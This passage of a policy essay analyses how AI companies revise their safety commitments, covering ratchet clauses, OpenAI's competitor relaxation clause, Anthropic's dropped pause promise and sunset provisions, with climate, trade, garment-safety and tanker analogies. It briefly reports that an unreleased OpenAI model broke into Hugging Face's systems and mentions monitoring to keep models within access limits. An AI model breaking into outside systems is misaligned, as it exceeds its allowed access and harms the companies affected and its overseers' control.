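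Amounts like these hardly matter to the large developers covered by SB 53, which have yearly revenues of more than $500 million, but legal fees and bad publicity could make *F* much larger than the fine. A vague promise is also safer for a firm than a precise one, because the authorities would struggle to prove a breach, which lowers *d*. Firm A might therefore keep its promise to test "regularly" but remove the number of months.

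In Zhu's data, changes to existing commitments were not more likely to loosen them after SB 53 took effect. The share that did was 78% in the six revisions before 2026 and 72% in the six since. Companies added 52 commitments in the earlier revisions and 121 in the later ones, though 57 of the 121 were Meta's. The law may have led companies to cover subjects they had previously ignored, but the comparison can't establish this because the EU code arrived at about the same time and different companies revised in each period. Disclosure did not improve, as the strict silent rate was 60% before 2026 and 67% after.

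Microsoft's revision shows more directly how a legal minimum can lead a company to lower its own standard. Microsoft went from discussing its framework every six months to every twelve, explaining that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft could have kept its six-month schedule under either.

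Companies can also keep their ambitious commitments in a separate document from the legally enforceable ones, which lets them set high goals without risking a fine each time they fall short. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it will use other documents where legal requirements differ from the policy or go beyond it. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its older Preparedness Framework. With this separation, the authorities may not be able to enforce the promises the public knows best. However, SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company couldn't safely advertise a voluntary promise that it had stopped following.

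A minimum standard reduces companies' incentive to put less in their frameworks. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets companies choose their own thresholds. The EU code specifies the contents in more detail, so a signatory that removed outside testing from its framework might have to show the AI Office that it still met the code. California may move in the same direction. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November. Soon afterwards, CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported on a bill that would set "speed limits" for AI development.

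Version 2 of Firm A's code could set a minimum without waiting for a legislature by stating the security and testing requirements itself, instead of requiring each signatory to follow whatever its own framework contains. Firm A could then revise its framework freely, but it could not loosen those requirements without openly breaking the code or leaving it. For promises that go beyond the minimum, the code could require Firm A to publish each proposed weakening beside the old wording before acting on it.

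## Ratchet clauses and clauses that allow relaxation

A ratchet clause lets parties change a commitment in only one direction, which in a safety code means making it stricter. Drafters might want such a clause because three quarters of the changes that AI developers made to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. A conditional relaxation clause, by contrast, lets a party loosen its safeguards if a competitor acts without comparable ones.

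### What a ratchet compares

Suppose Firm A promised at signing to test its models every six months and later changed this to every three. A standstill clause would only require it to keep its original promise, so it could return to six months. A ratchet clause moves the baseline with each improvement, so Firm A would have to keep testing every three months.

Drafters also have to decide whether the baseline is what a party promises or what it does. If the baseline is what it promises, Firm A can test more often than it promised for a while and then return to the promised rate. If the baseline is what it does, every extra precaution becomes permanent, even one that Firm A only meant to try out.

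Many revisions tighten one part of a text and loosen another. Let *s* be the strictness of a requirement and *w* its importance. A ratchet can apply to each requirement separately, permitting a revision only if

new *s* ≥ old *s*, for every requirement

It can also apply to the text as a whole, permitting a revision if

sum of *w* × new *s* ≥ sum of *w* × old *s*

Suppose Firm A wants to double the interval between its tests and spend the savings on an outside tester. The longer interval adds 3 units of risk, and the outside tester removes 8. The separate ratchet forbids this revision even though it would reduce risk by a net 5 units. The overall ratchet permits it, but somebody has to estimate both effects, and Firm A has a reason to exaggerate how much risk the tester removes.

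Zhu counts mixed changes as weakenings, which works like the separate ratchet. The coding rules also cover lists. If a company promised tests "including" one for biological weapons and later dropped that test, Zhu counted a material change, but not if the company had named the test after "for example", because the general promise stood without it.

Such judgements can be fairly consistent. When Zhu had the same AI model recode all 710 commitments three times, agreement between the runs on what had happened to each commitment was 0.90 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But a single model may repeat its errors, and no company had money at stake in the answers.

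### Climate pledges that should only get stronger

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country submits a climate pledge every five years. Article 4.3 states that each new pledge "will represent a progression beyond" the current one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Article 4.11 lets a country adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition".

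Each country explains for itself why its new pledge is a progression, and no international body can reject the pledge. The negotiators also wrote "will" instead of the more clearly binding "shall". But the International Court of Justice found in a July 2025 advisory opinion that the progression standard limits countries' discretion.

Most countries have strengthened their pledges, but some have weakened theirs without changing the headline percentage. Brazil had promised to cut emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030. In 2020 it kept the 43% but raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes, so the pledge allowed about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. Brazil returned to roughly the original limit in 2023.

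In 2020, Mexico left its pledged emissions cut at 22% but raised the forecast used to measure it, which allowed about 14 million more tonnes of emissions a year. A Mexican court suspended the new pledge after Greenpeace challenged it, and in 2022 the government promised a 35% cut. Russia's pledge became stricter on paper, moving from 70–75% of 1990 emissions to 70%. But Russia was already emitting only about half as much as in 1990, counting what its forests absorb.

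The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2021 that the new round of pledges would cut projected 2030 emissions by 7.5%, while limiting warming to 2°C required a 30% cut. In November 2025 it projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully carried out their latest pledges, compared with 2.6 to 2.8°C in the previous year's projection. Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of that improvement, and the agency expected the US withdrawal from the agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. Only 60 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the end of September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

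Pledges have mostly moved in the right direction, but it's hard to credit the ratchet with much of this because clean energy also became far cheaper over the same years. The agreement can't make a country submit a stronger pledge on time or remain a party. In 2017, President Trump's advisers argued over whether Article 4.11 allowed the United States to weaken its pledge without leaving the agreement. Many of the diplomats who had negotiated the text thought it did, but White House lawyers worried that a court might disagree. Trump announced the US withdrawal that June. Other motives may well have decided the matter, but the episode shows how a ratchet can make withdrawing look safer than weakening a pledge.

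### Trade agreements that lock in each reform

Ratchet clauses in trade agreements are more precise. The CPTPP, an agreement among mostly Pacific countries, lets each government keep existing restrictions on foreign companies if it lists them. A government may amend a listed restriction only if the amendment does not make it more restrictive than it was "immediately before the amendment".

Suppose a country lets foreigners own at most 49% of a telephone company when it signs the agreement, and voluntarily raises the limit to 75% three years later. Under a standstill clause it could go back to 49%, but under the ratchet it can't go below 75%. The ratchet's baseline is the law currently in force, so the reform becomes an international obligation.

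Supporters of ratchet clauses value the certainty for foreign investors, who would hesitate to build a network if the government could later force them to sell part of it. Critics object that a government will avoid a reform it cannot undo, even one worth trying. The European Parliament raised a similar concern in 2016 about a proposed services agreement. It wanted negotiators to exclude sensitive sectors such as public services from ratchet clauses, so that governments could bring privatised services back under public control.

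This objection is hard to test, because reforms that governments never tried leave no record. Governments can avoid the problem by listing sectors in which they reserve the right to add new restrictions. But the CPTPP's negotiators took the objection seriously enough to make an exception for Vietnam. For its first three years in the agreement, Vietnam could reverse a reform as long as its rules were no more restrictive than when it joined and it protected investors who had already relied on the reform.

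### Chip rules that could only become more permissive

A safety ratchet can move rules in either direction, stricter or looser. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and enforce internationally agreed rules on its use. One option they consider is a ratchet that would allow those rules to change only by becoming more permissive.

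Aarne and Petrie favor a permissive ratchet because a country that installs thousands of these chips might worry that other governments will later add arbitrary restrictions or make the chips report to someone abroad. The ratchet removes that worry. It is also simple to build, because designers only have to leave updates optional, and owners will then install only those that give them something they want. Aarne and Petrie consider most other limits on future rules, such as a ban on rules that disadvantage a particular country, much harder to express in software.

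They think this ratchet would often be unreasonable, because governments would usually want to start with loose rules and tighten them as evidence of danger appeared. If updates are optional, there is also no way to force owners to fix a security flaw in the original software.

A ratchet that only allows rules to be loosened makes sense if the first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI incident that convinces governments the danger is real but leaves its extent unclear. The chips might then block every computation above a moderate size, and governments would add exceptions for types of work they found to be safe. But more efficient algorithms could eventually make computations below the size limit dangerous, and the ratchet would prevent governments from lowering the limit.

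A permissive ratchet protects the chip's owner from new restrictions, while a strict one protects the public from weaker safeguards. Both are based on the assumption that errors in the direction they permit are easier to tolerate.

### What it costs to make a safeguard permanent

Suppose a firm is considering a new safeguard and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a mistake. If the safeguard is right, it provides 2 units of benefit a year for five years. If it is a mistake, it does 6 units of harm a year, perhaps because it blocks useful work without stopping any attacks.

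If the firm can drop a mistaken safeguard after one year, its expected value is

0.7 × (2 × 5) − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2

If it can never drop the safeguard, the expected value is

0.7 × (2 × 5) − 0.3 × (6 × 5) = −2

A cautious firm will adopt a safeguard that will probably turn out well if it can relax it later, but will refuse the same safeguard under a ratchet. The ratchet is meant to preserve safeguards, but here it deters the firm from adopting one.

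| When the firm can drop a mistaken safeguard | Expected value |
|---|---|
| After 1 year | 5.2 |
| After 2 years | 3.4 |
| After 3 years | 1.6 |
| After 4 years | −0.2 |
| Never | −2.0 |

Any procedure that corrects mistakes within three years keeps the value positive, so the firm doesn't need complete freedom to reverse itself. The three-year limit leaves time for an outside evaluator to check whether the safeguard failed.

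The example leaves out the reason for having a ratchet, which is that a firm may also drop a safeguard that works. Let *q* be the chance that it does so after the first year, *p* the chance that the safeguard is a mistake, *b* the yearly benefit if it is right and *c* the yearly cost if it is wrong. Once the first year is over, a ratchet preserves an expected benefit of (1 − *p*) × *q* × *b* a year and imposes an expected cost of *p* × *c*. It is better than freedom to reverse if

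*q* > (*p* × *c*) / ((1 − *p*) × *b*)

With a 30% chance of a mistake, the right side is about 1.3, which no probability can reach, so the ratchet is worse even if the firm would certainly abandon a good safeguard. With a 5% chance of a mistake, the right side falls to about 0.16, so a ratchet is better if the firm has more than a 16% chance of abandoning a good safeguard. Ratchets therefore suit well-understood precautions that companies are tempted to skip, such as limiting how many employees can copy a model's weights, but are a poor fit for new kinds of tests.

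The public may also want a safeguard that the firm would refuse, because preventing a catastrophe mostly benefits other people, while the firm pays if the safeguard is a mistake. If the values above are the firm's own, a benefit to the public of more than 2 would make even the permanent safeguard worth having, but the firm would accept it only if the law required it or someone paid the firm to.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors' safeguards

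Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, deals with a competitor that develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability. It must also meet these conditions:

- It assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
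- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentioned only a competitor that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a competitor that only develops one, which outsiders would find much harder to check. The framework does not require anyone outside OpenAI to confirm the facts, and OpenAI also assesses the overall risk.

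A reasonable argument for the clause is that if a competitor's model freely explains how to make a weapon, a person whom OpenAI refuses can ask that model instead. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 40 units of harm a year if no such alternative existed. It would prevent only 4 units if 90% of the people it stops switched to the competitor, but 28 if 30% did. OpenAI's response should therefore depend on how close a substitute the other model is.

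This reasoning works only for misuse by customers. OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against a model that causes harm on its own, such as limits on what it can access. A competitor's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to escape those limits, so it gives OpenAI no reason to loosen them. Section 4.3 doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of risk.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not attach section 4.3's conditions to that decision. A competitor with weak safeguards could therefore influence what OpenAI considers sufficient without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

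### Whether the 2026 rewrite keeps the clause

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, appeared close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) but did not mention the clause on competitors.

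OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework, although the 2025 text had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Neither document settles what will happen to the clause.

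The practical changes OpenAI announced in August all made its safeguards stricter. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold and isolated risky work from the internet. It estimated that its new monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A competitor that skips such monitoring can use that computing power for its products, so the pressure to use a relaxation clause will grow as safeguards require more resources.

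The law may limit how far OpenAI could loosen safeguards under section 4.3. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it is the document California's law covers, and that it also summarises the framework the EU code requires. Loosening a safeguard would not release OpenAI from its obligations under the law or the code.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic instead dropped the promise to pause that it had made in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* shows that the promise did not depend on what competitors did.

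Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It said that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

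Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biology, its models passed most quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and newer models were available before such studies ended. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards needed for later models. A report by the research organisation RAND described its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

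Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. That reason is fair, but it doesn't explain why the company had to give up the pause completely. It could have kept an unconditional promise for safeguards within its power, such as monitoring its staff and models, and made only the rest depend on other companies.

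The new policy instead makes promises that depend on competitors. In the July 2026 version, these promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, while it keeps a significant lead |
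| Every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If a single competitor is close behind with poor safeguards, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Its duty to delay begins only once it has strong evidence that it leads or that its competitors are careful, so it has no such duty while it is uncertain. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, keeps the strict rule in place until OpenAI confirms that a competitor is careless.

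### Criticism, and a pause without a promise

Much of the criticism concerned trust more than strategy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. But in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had used the same image more than a dozen times to describe how firmly the old policy bound them, and had presented that policy as an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company.

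The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. The second conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build filters meant to block help with biological and chemical weapons. But other people can't rely much on a promise that a company can delete before it becomes hard to keep.

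Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway, pausing general releases so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) also described a training delay. A training delay and a release pause are different steps, and a company could end one while continuing the other.

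The pause weakens the fear that Anthropic would never slow down without a promise. It also weakens the company's own argument that pausing unilaterally makes little sense, at least for short pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news, although one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

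Outside pressure may have helped, since Nolan noted mounting criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners who were once Anthropic's closest allies. The company gave up the obligation in February. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least argue that a pause had to last until the safeguards were ready.

A ratchet like the one in trade agreements would not have solved this. If the code compared each company's current practice with its earlier practice, Anthropic could not have resumed releases without breaking the code, so it would probably never have paused.

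### How one refusal can loosen everyone's rules

In the ten-firm example, suppose Firm A stays on version 1 and removes 20 units of risk. The other nine accept version 2 and remove 40 units each, 8 of them through outside testing. Each of the nine also has a clause like OpenAI's, which lets it lower its safeguards as long as they stay above Firm A's.

| Response of the nine other firms | Units each removes | Total, including Firm A |
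|---|---|---|
| Keep all of version 2 | 40 | 380 |
| Drop outside testing only | 32 | 308 |
| Drop to just above Firm A | 21 | 209 |

Firm A's refusal alone lowers the total removed by 20 units, but the other firms' responses could lower it by another 171, almost back to the 200 units that all ten firms removed under version 1.

OpenAI's condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but it may fail if each firm applies it alone. A firm that drops from 40 units to 21 reduces the total of 380 by 19, or 5%. It might honestly call that too small to be meaningful, and eight other firms could conclude the same.

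The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor limits how far safeguards can fall. Firm A is already the weakest, so it can't use the clause to weaken its safeguards further, and the other firms have to stay above its level. But the clause doesn't prevent Firm A from weakening its safeguards for some other reason, and the other firms could then weaken theirs too.

Mistakes can also set off the process. Firms rarely know how well a competitor protects its models. If each of the nine firms independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that Firm A's safeguards are poor, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Once that firm loosens its own rules, its competitors may cite the change as a reason to loosen theirs too.

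Public notice helps because Firm A can correct a false accusation, and customers can see which firms have loosened which safeguards. It works best when given before the change takes effect. But competitors also learn from it that they may be able to loosen their own safeguards, so notice can't be the only protection.

Outside confirmation replaces nine judgements with one. An evaluator with access to both companies could check whether Firm A's model has the dangerous capability, whether its safeguards are worse and how many people would switch to that model. The evaluator should also estimate the combined effect if every firm entitled to loosen its safeguards did so. Companies may refuse to share these details with an evaluator they don't trust, so the code should require them to agree to access when they sign.

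A floor limits the damage even if the evaluator is wrong. If the nine firms may drop outside testing but must keep everything else in version 2, the total can't fall below 308 unless Firm A gets worse. The floor should be a fixed standard, because a floor defined only as being above the weakest competitor falls when that competitor gets worse.

Drafters could avoid this by leaving out the relaxation clause. But some firms would then refuse a strict version 2, because they would have no way to respond to a careless rival, and a strict code can already lose members. The clause may also discourage Firm A from declining version 2, since its cost advantage would shrink if competitors could loosen their rules too.

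### Firm A under both devices

A ratchet in version 1 would stop Firm A from falling below version 1 while it remained a signatory, but it would not force Firm A to accept version 2. To move Firm A to version 2, the code would still need some form of default updating, or something that made the new version more attractive.

The ratchet could even make Firm A more likely to decline. If Firm A values outside testing as the firm in the earlier example did, it will accept a test that it can drop after a year but refuse a permanent one. The signatories could instead offer a trial like Vietnam's, in which Firm A would adopt outside testing for two years and an evaluator would then decide whether the tests had found anything useful or had leaked the firm's secrets. With a correction after two years, the expected value is 3.4, so Firm A should accept.

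A ratchet suits security better because version 2's stronger protection for model weights is less likely to be a mistake, and Firm A will always be tempted to save money on it. The code could make the level of protection permanent but let Firm A replace one method with another if an evaluator agreed that the new one was at least as strong. If Firm A voluntarily went beyond version 2, for example by delaying a release, the ratchet should not make that extra caution mandatory.

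If Firm A still declines to sign, that alone should not let the others loosen their rules. Firm A might protect its models just as well but dislike the code's testers. The other firms should have to show that Firm A has released a model, perhaps Model M, with a specific dangerous capability and weaker safeguards against it.

Even then, they could loosen only their safeguards against misuse of that capability, and only as far as version 1. Their security and their controls on a model's own behaviour would stay at version 2. The permission would lapse if Firm A withdrew Model M or gave it comparable safeguards. If Firm A had published the model's weights, the capability would remain available to anyone with a copy, and the evaluator would have to decide how much the other firms' safeguards could still help.

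## Sunset provisions for commitments, exemptions and old versions

A sunset provision sets a date or event on which a commitment, an exemption or an old version ends unless the parties renew it, whereas a ratchet clause has no end date.

The effect of a sunset provision depends on what expires. Suppose the signatories of Firm A's code agree on nothing before the expiry date. If the code itself expires, every signatory has fewer duties. If Model M's exemption expires, Firm A has more duties. If only version 1 expires, Firm A must accept version 2 or leave the code.

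### Four versions of the Bangladesh factory accord

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed an accord on fire and building safety. Independent engineers would inspect the brands' supplier factories, the brands would make sure the factories could afford repairs, and unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. The accord lasted five years, and the parties have since signed three successive replacements.

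| Text | Term | Brands that signed | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Five years | More than 200 | Inspections and repairs in Bangladesh |
| 2018 | Three years | About 190 | More protection for workers' right to organise, and optional coverage of home textiles |
| 2021 | 26 months | 200 by May 2023 | A plan to expand to other countries |
| 2023 | Three years, then three more automatically | 300 | One framework for Bangladesh and Pakistan |

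The figure of 200 comes from International Accord (2023). The later figure of 300 is the highest for any version, according to the International Accord. Brands keep joining during each term, so the counts are not exactly comparable. Still, the parties widened the accord several times without losing many members.

Each expiry let brands leave without breaking a promise. Most stayed, perhaps because unions and campaigners would have noticed if they had left. The parties also made some of the expansion optional. A brand that had signed the main text still had to sign separately for Pakistan. International Accord's *35 global brands & retailers sign Pakistan Accord on health & safety* (2023) shows that only 35 had done so by February 2023.

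A rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, also began in 2013 with a five-year term. Its members included Walmart and Gap. It closed at the end of 2018 without being renewed, and some of its members set up a successor.

The parties were still negotiating when the 2018 text of the accord was due to expire in May 2021, so they extended it by three months. The automatic renewal in the 2023 text removes the risk of a lapse for one term, but it also removes an occasion to reconsider the accord's provisions.

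### A cybersecurity law that lapsed by accident

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical details of cyberattacks with the government or each other. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act shields these companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and disclosure requirements, as long as they follow rules such as removing personal information. Congress gave the Act a ten-year term.

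The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) expired on 30 September 2025, just as the federal government shut down, after lawmakers had tried several times to extend it (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins*, 2025). Congress revived the Act on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again for several days (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). The next renewal, signed on 3 February, ran through September and covered the gap retroactively (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Congress had let the Act lapse at two of its first three expiry dates.

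Congress never decided to abandon the Act. A House committee voted unanimously to renew it until 2035, and the Trump administration wants a simple extension. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, will support a long renewal only if Congress also restricts how officials may press social media companies about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that only the House version of that bill includes one.

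The lapses seem to have done little immediate damage. Halcyon, a cybersecurity company, said it would keep sharing information as though the Act still applied, according to MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo, Experts Warn*. Michael Daniel, who leads an industry group for sharing such information, told Roll Call there had not been "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from taking part. But Halcyon expected Congress to renew the Act, and companies might behave differently if they thought an expiry was final.

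The deadline has not led Congress to improve the law either. The Act doesn't specifically address AI, and Daniel wants it to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Daniel suggests renewing the Act unchanged for a few years to give Congress time to write the update that the ten-year deadline was supposed to prompt.

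### The 2023 White House commitments

Some commitments end when a specified event happens, not on a set date. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised President Biden that they would test models before release, protect model weights and share information about risks, among other things. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* states that the companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

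The text doesn't assign anyone to decide when that has happened. California's SB 53 covers some of the same issues, and the EU's AI Act covers others. A company could argue that these laws have already ended its commitments, while a critic could reply that the White House plainly meant federal regulation, which Congress has not passed. The 2026 White House Accord can't settle the matter because it creates no regulatory requirements.

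In practice, the commitments have neither ended nor received much attention. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' promises did not depend on it. Soon afterwards, Anthropic removed a reference to the commitments from its website, then said after criticism that it still stood by them. That year, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they were keeping their promises. The average score was 53% overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights. Low scores may partly reflect secrecy about security, but outsiders can't rely on precautions they have no evidence of.

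### Whether a deadline leads to a real review

The main argument for sunsets is that lawmakers will know more later. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) starts from the premise that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. Gersen argues that this difference matters most for newly recognised risks, where the first version of a rule is likely to have mistakes.

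Legislators do not always use the opportunity. In one of Gersen's examples, the US Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and in 1986 it made extensive changes when it renewed the law on cleaning up toxic waste. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical, arguing that sunsets tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. These arguments rest largely on individual cases, and Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) noted in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that there were few empirical studies.

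Texas tries to guarantee a review by prescribing each step. A state agency evaluates itself, then the staff of a sunset commission analyse its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that the legislature keep, reform or abolish the agency. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the commission reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025.

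Other states found such reviews disappointing, and several repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with audits. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the first reviews removed the least useful programmes, after which agencies learned to survive them and the process became routine. It also summarises a study by Jones and Quandt that associates sunset laws with a 27% rise in a state's economic output per person within ten years. That rise is far too large to credit to reviews of state agencies, and the estimate shrinks when the researchers exclude states without good comparisons. Their conclusion that a review needs a credible threat of closure is more plausible.

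A short term can also distort the evidence that a review needs. Gersen points out that when compliance is expensive, firms that expect a rule to expire will do less than they would under a permanent one. A developer might not hire a permanent testing team for a one-year code. The code would then appear to have achieved little by the end of the year, partly because developers expected it to expire.

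### Who gains bargaining power as the date approaches

Opponents of an expiring rule can end it by blocking its renewal, without assembling the support needed to repeal a permanent rule. They can also demand something unrelated in return for allowing renewal. Paul's position on the cybersecurity law is one example.

In another case, the Texas legislature ended its 2017 regular session without renewing the state medical board and several other agencies. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had blocked the renewal bill to gain leverage for other measures, including restrictions on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor then called a special session, which gave Patrick a second chance to pass the restrictions, but the legislature renewed the agencies without passing them.

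This power can also serve the purpose of a review. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the prospect of expiry as making legislators' veto over state agencies credible. Similarly, signatories who want stricter tests could refuse to renew a weak code. But the others may not believe the threat if they know these signatories value even a weak code.

Drafters sometimes offer a sunset to win over opponents. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked 1,639 US adults how much they supported a proposed law, varying its subject, its political slant and whether it would expire on a date, expire depending on an evaluation, or continue indefinitely. Sunsets did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The participants were not legislators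 or company executives, so the results are weak evidence of how Firm A would respond. Still, they give drafters a reason to ask Firm A what it would concede in return for an end date before offering one.

A commitment can also lapse whenever it comes up for renewal. Suppose the parties have a 10% chance of failing to renew a code each time its term ends.

| Length of each term | Renewals needed to cover ten years | Chance of no lapse in ten years |
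|---|---|---|
| One year | 9 | 39% |
| Three years | 3 | 73% |
| Five years | 1 | 90% |

Frequent reviews don't require frequent expiry dates. A code could stay in force until its signatories replaced it and still oblige them to review it every six months.

### How single-hull tankers lost their exemption

Failing to agree on renewal is less dangerous for an exemption than for a commitment, because when an exemption expires, the stricter rule applies. The International Maritime Organization put a time limit on its exemption for single-hull oil tankers, which have only one layer of steel between their oil and the sea. From 1992, it required new tankers above a certain size to have a double hull, but it let existing single-hull tankers keep operating until they reached a set age.

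The programme for existing tankers began in 1995 and allowed some to operate until they were 30 years old. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* explains that shipyards could not have converted the whole fleet at once without immense disruption to trade. According to the Council of the European Union, the last single-hull tankers could have stayed in service until 2026.

Two accidents shortened the schedule. The Erika, a 24-year-old single-hull tanker, broke up off France in December 1999, and IMO revised the schedule in April 2001. In November 2002, the 26-year-old Prestige broke up off Spain. The EU then adopted its own earlier phase-out, which took effect in October 2003 and which IMO immediately criticized, according to Marine Link's *EU Single-Hull Phase-Out Elicits IMO Scorn* (2003). Less than two months later, IMO accelerated its schedule too. Marine Link's *IMO Adopts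 Accelerated Single-Hull Tanker Phase-Out* (2003) reported that the final date for most of the remaining ships moved from 2015 to 2010, with exceptions for some that passed a special inspection.

The changes took ten years from the owner of a large tanker delivered in 1990 that met the pollution standards of its time.

| Schedule | Last year in service |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 2020 |
| 2001, after the Erika | 2015 |
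| 2003, after the Prestige | 2010, or up to 2015 if the ship passed the inspection and its flag state agreed |

An owner who had planned around the 1992 schedule could fairly complain, since prospective grandfathering is meant to fix the length of protection before anyone invests. But IMO had learned more about the danger of old tankers. Both ships broke up in heavy seas, while double hulls help mainly in collisions and groundings. The accidents were therefore arguably better evidence against old ships than against single hulls, and the age-based schedule addressed both.

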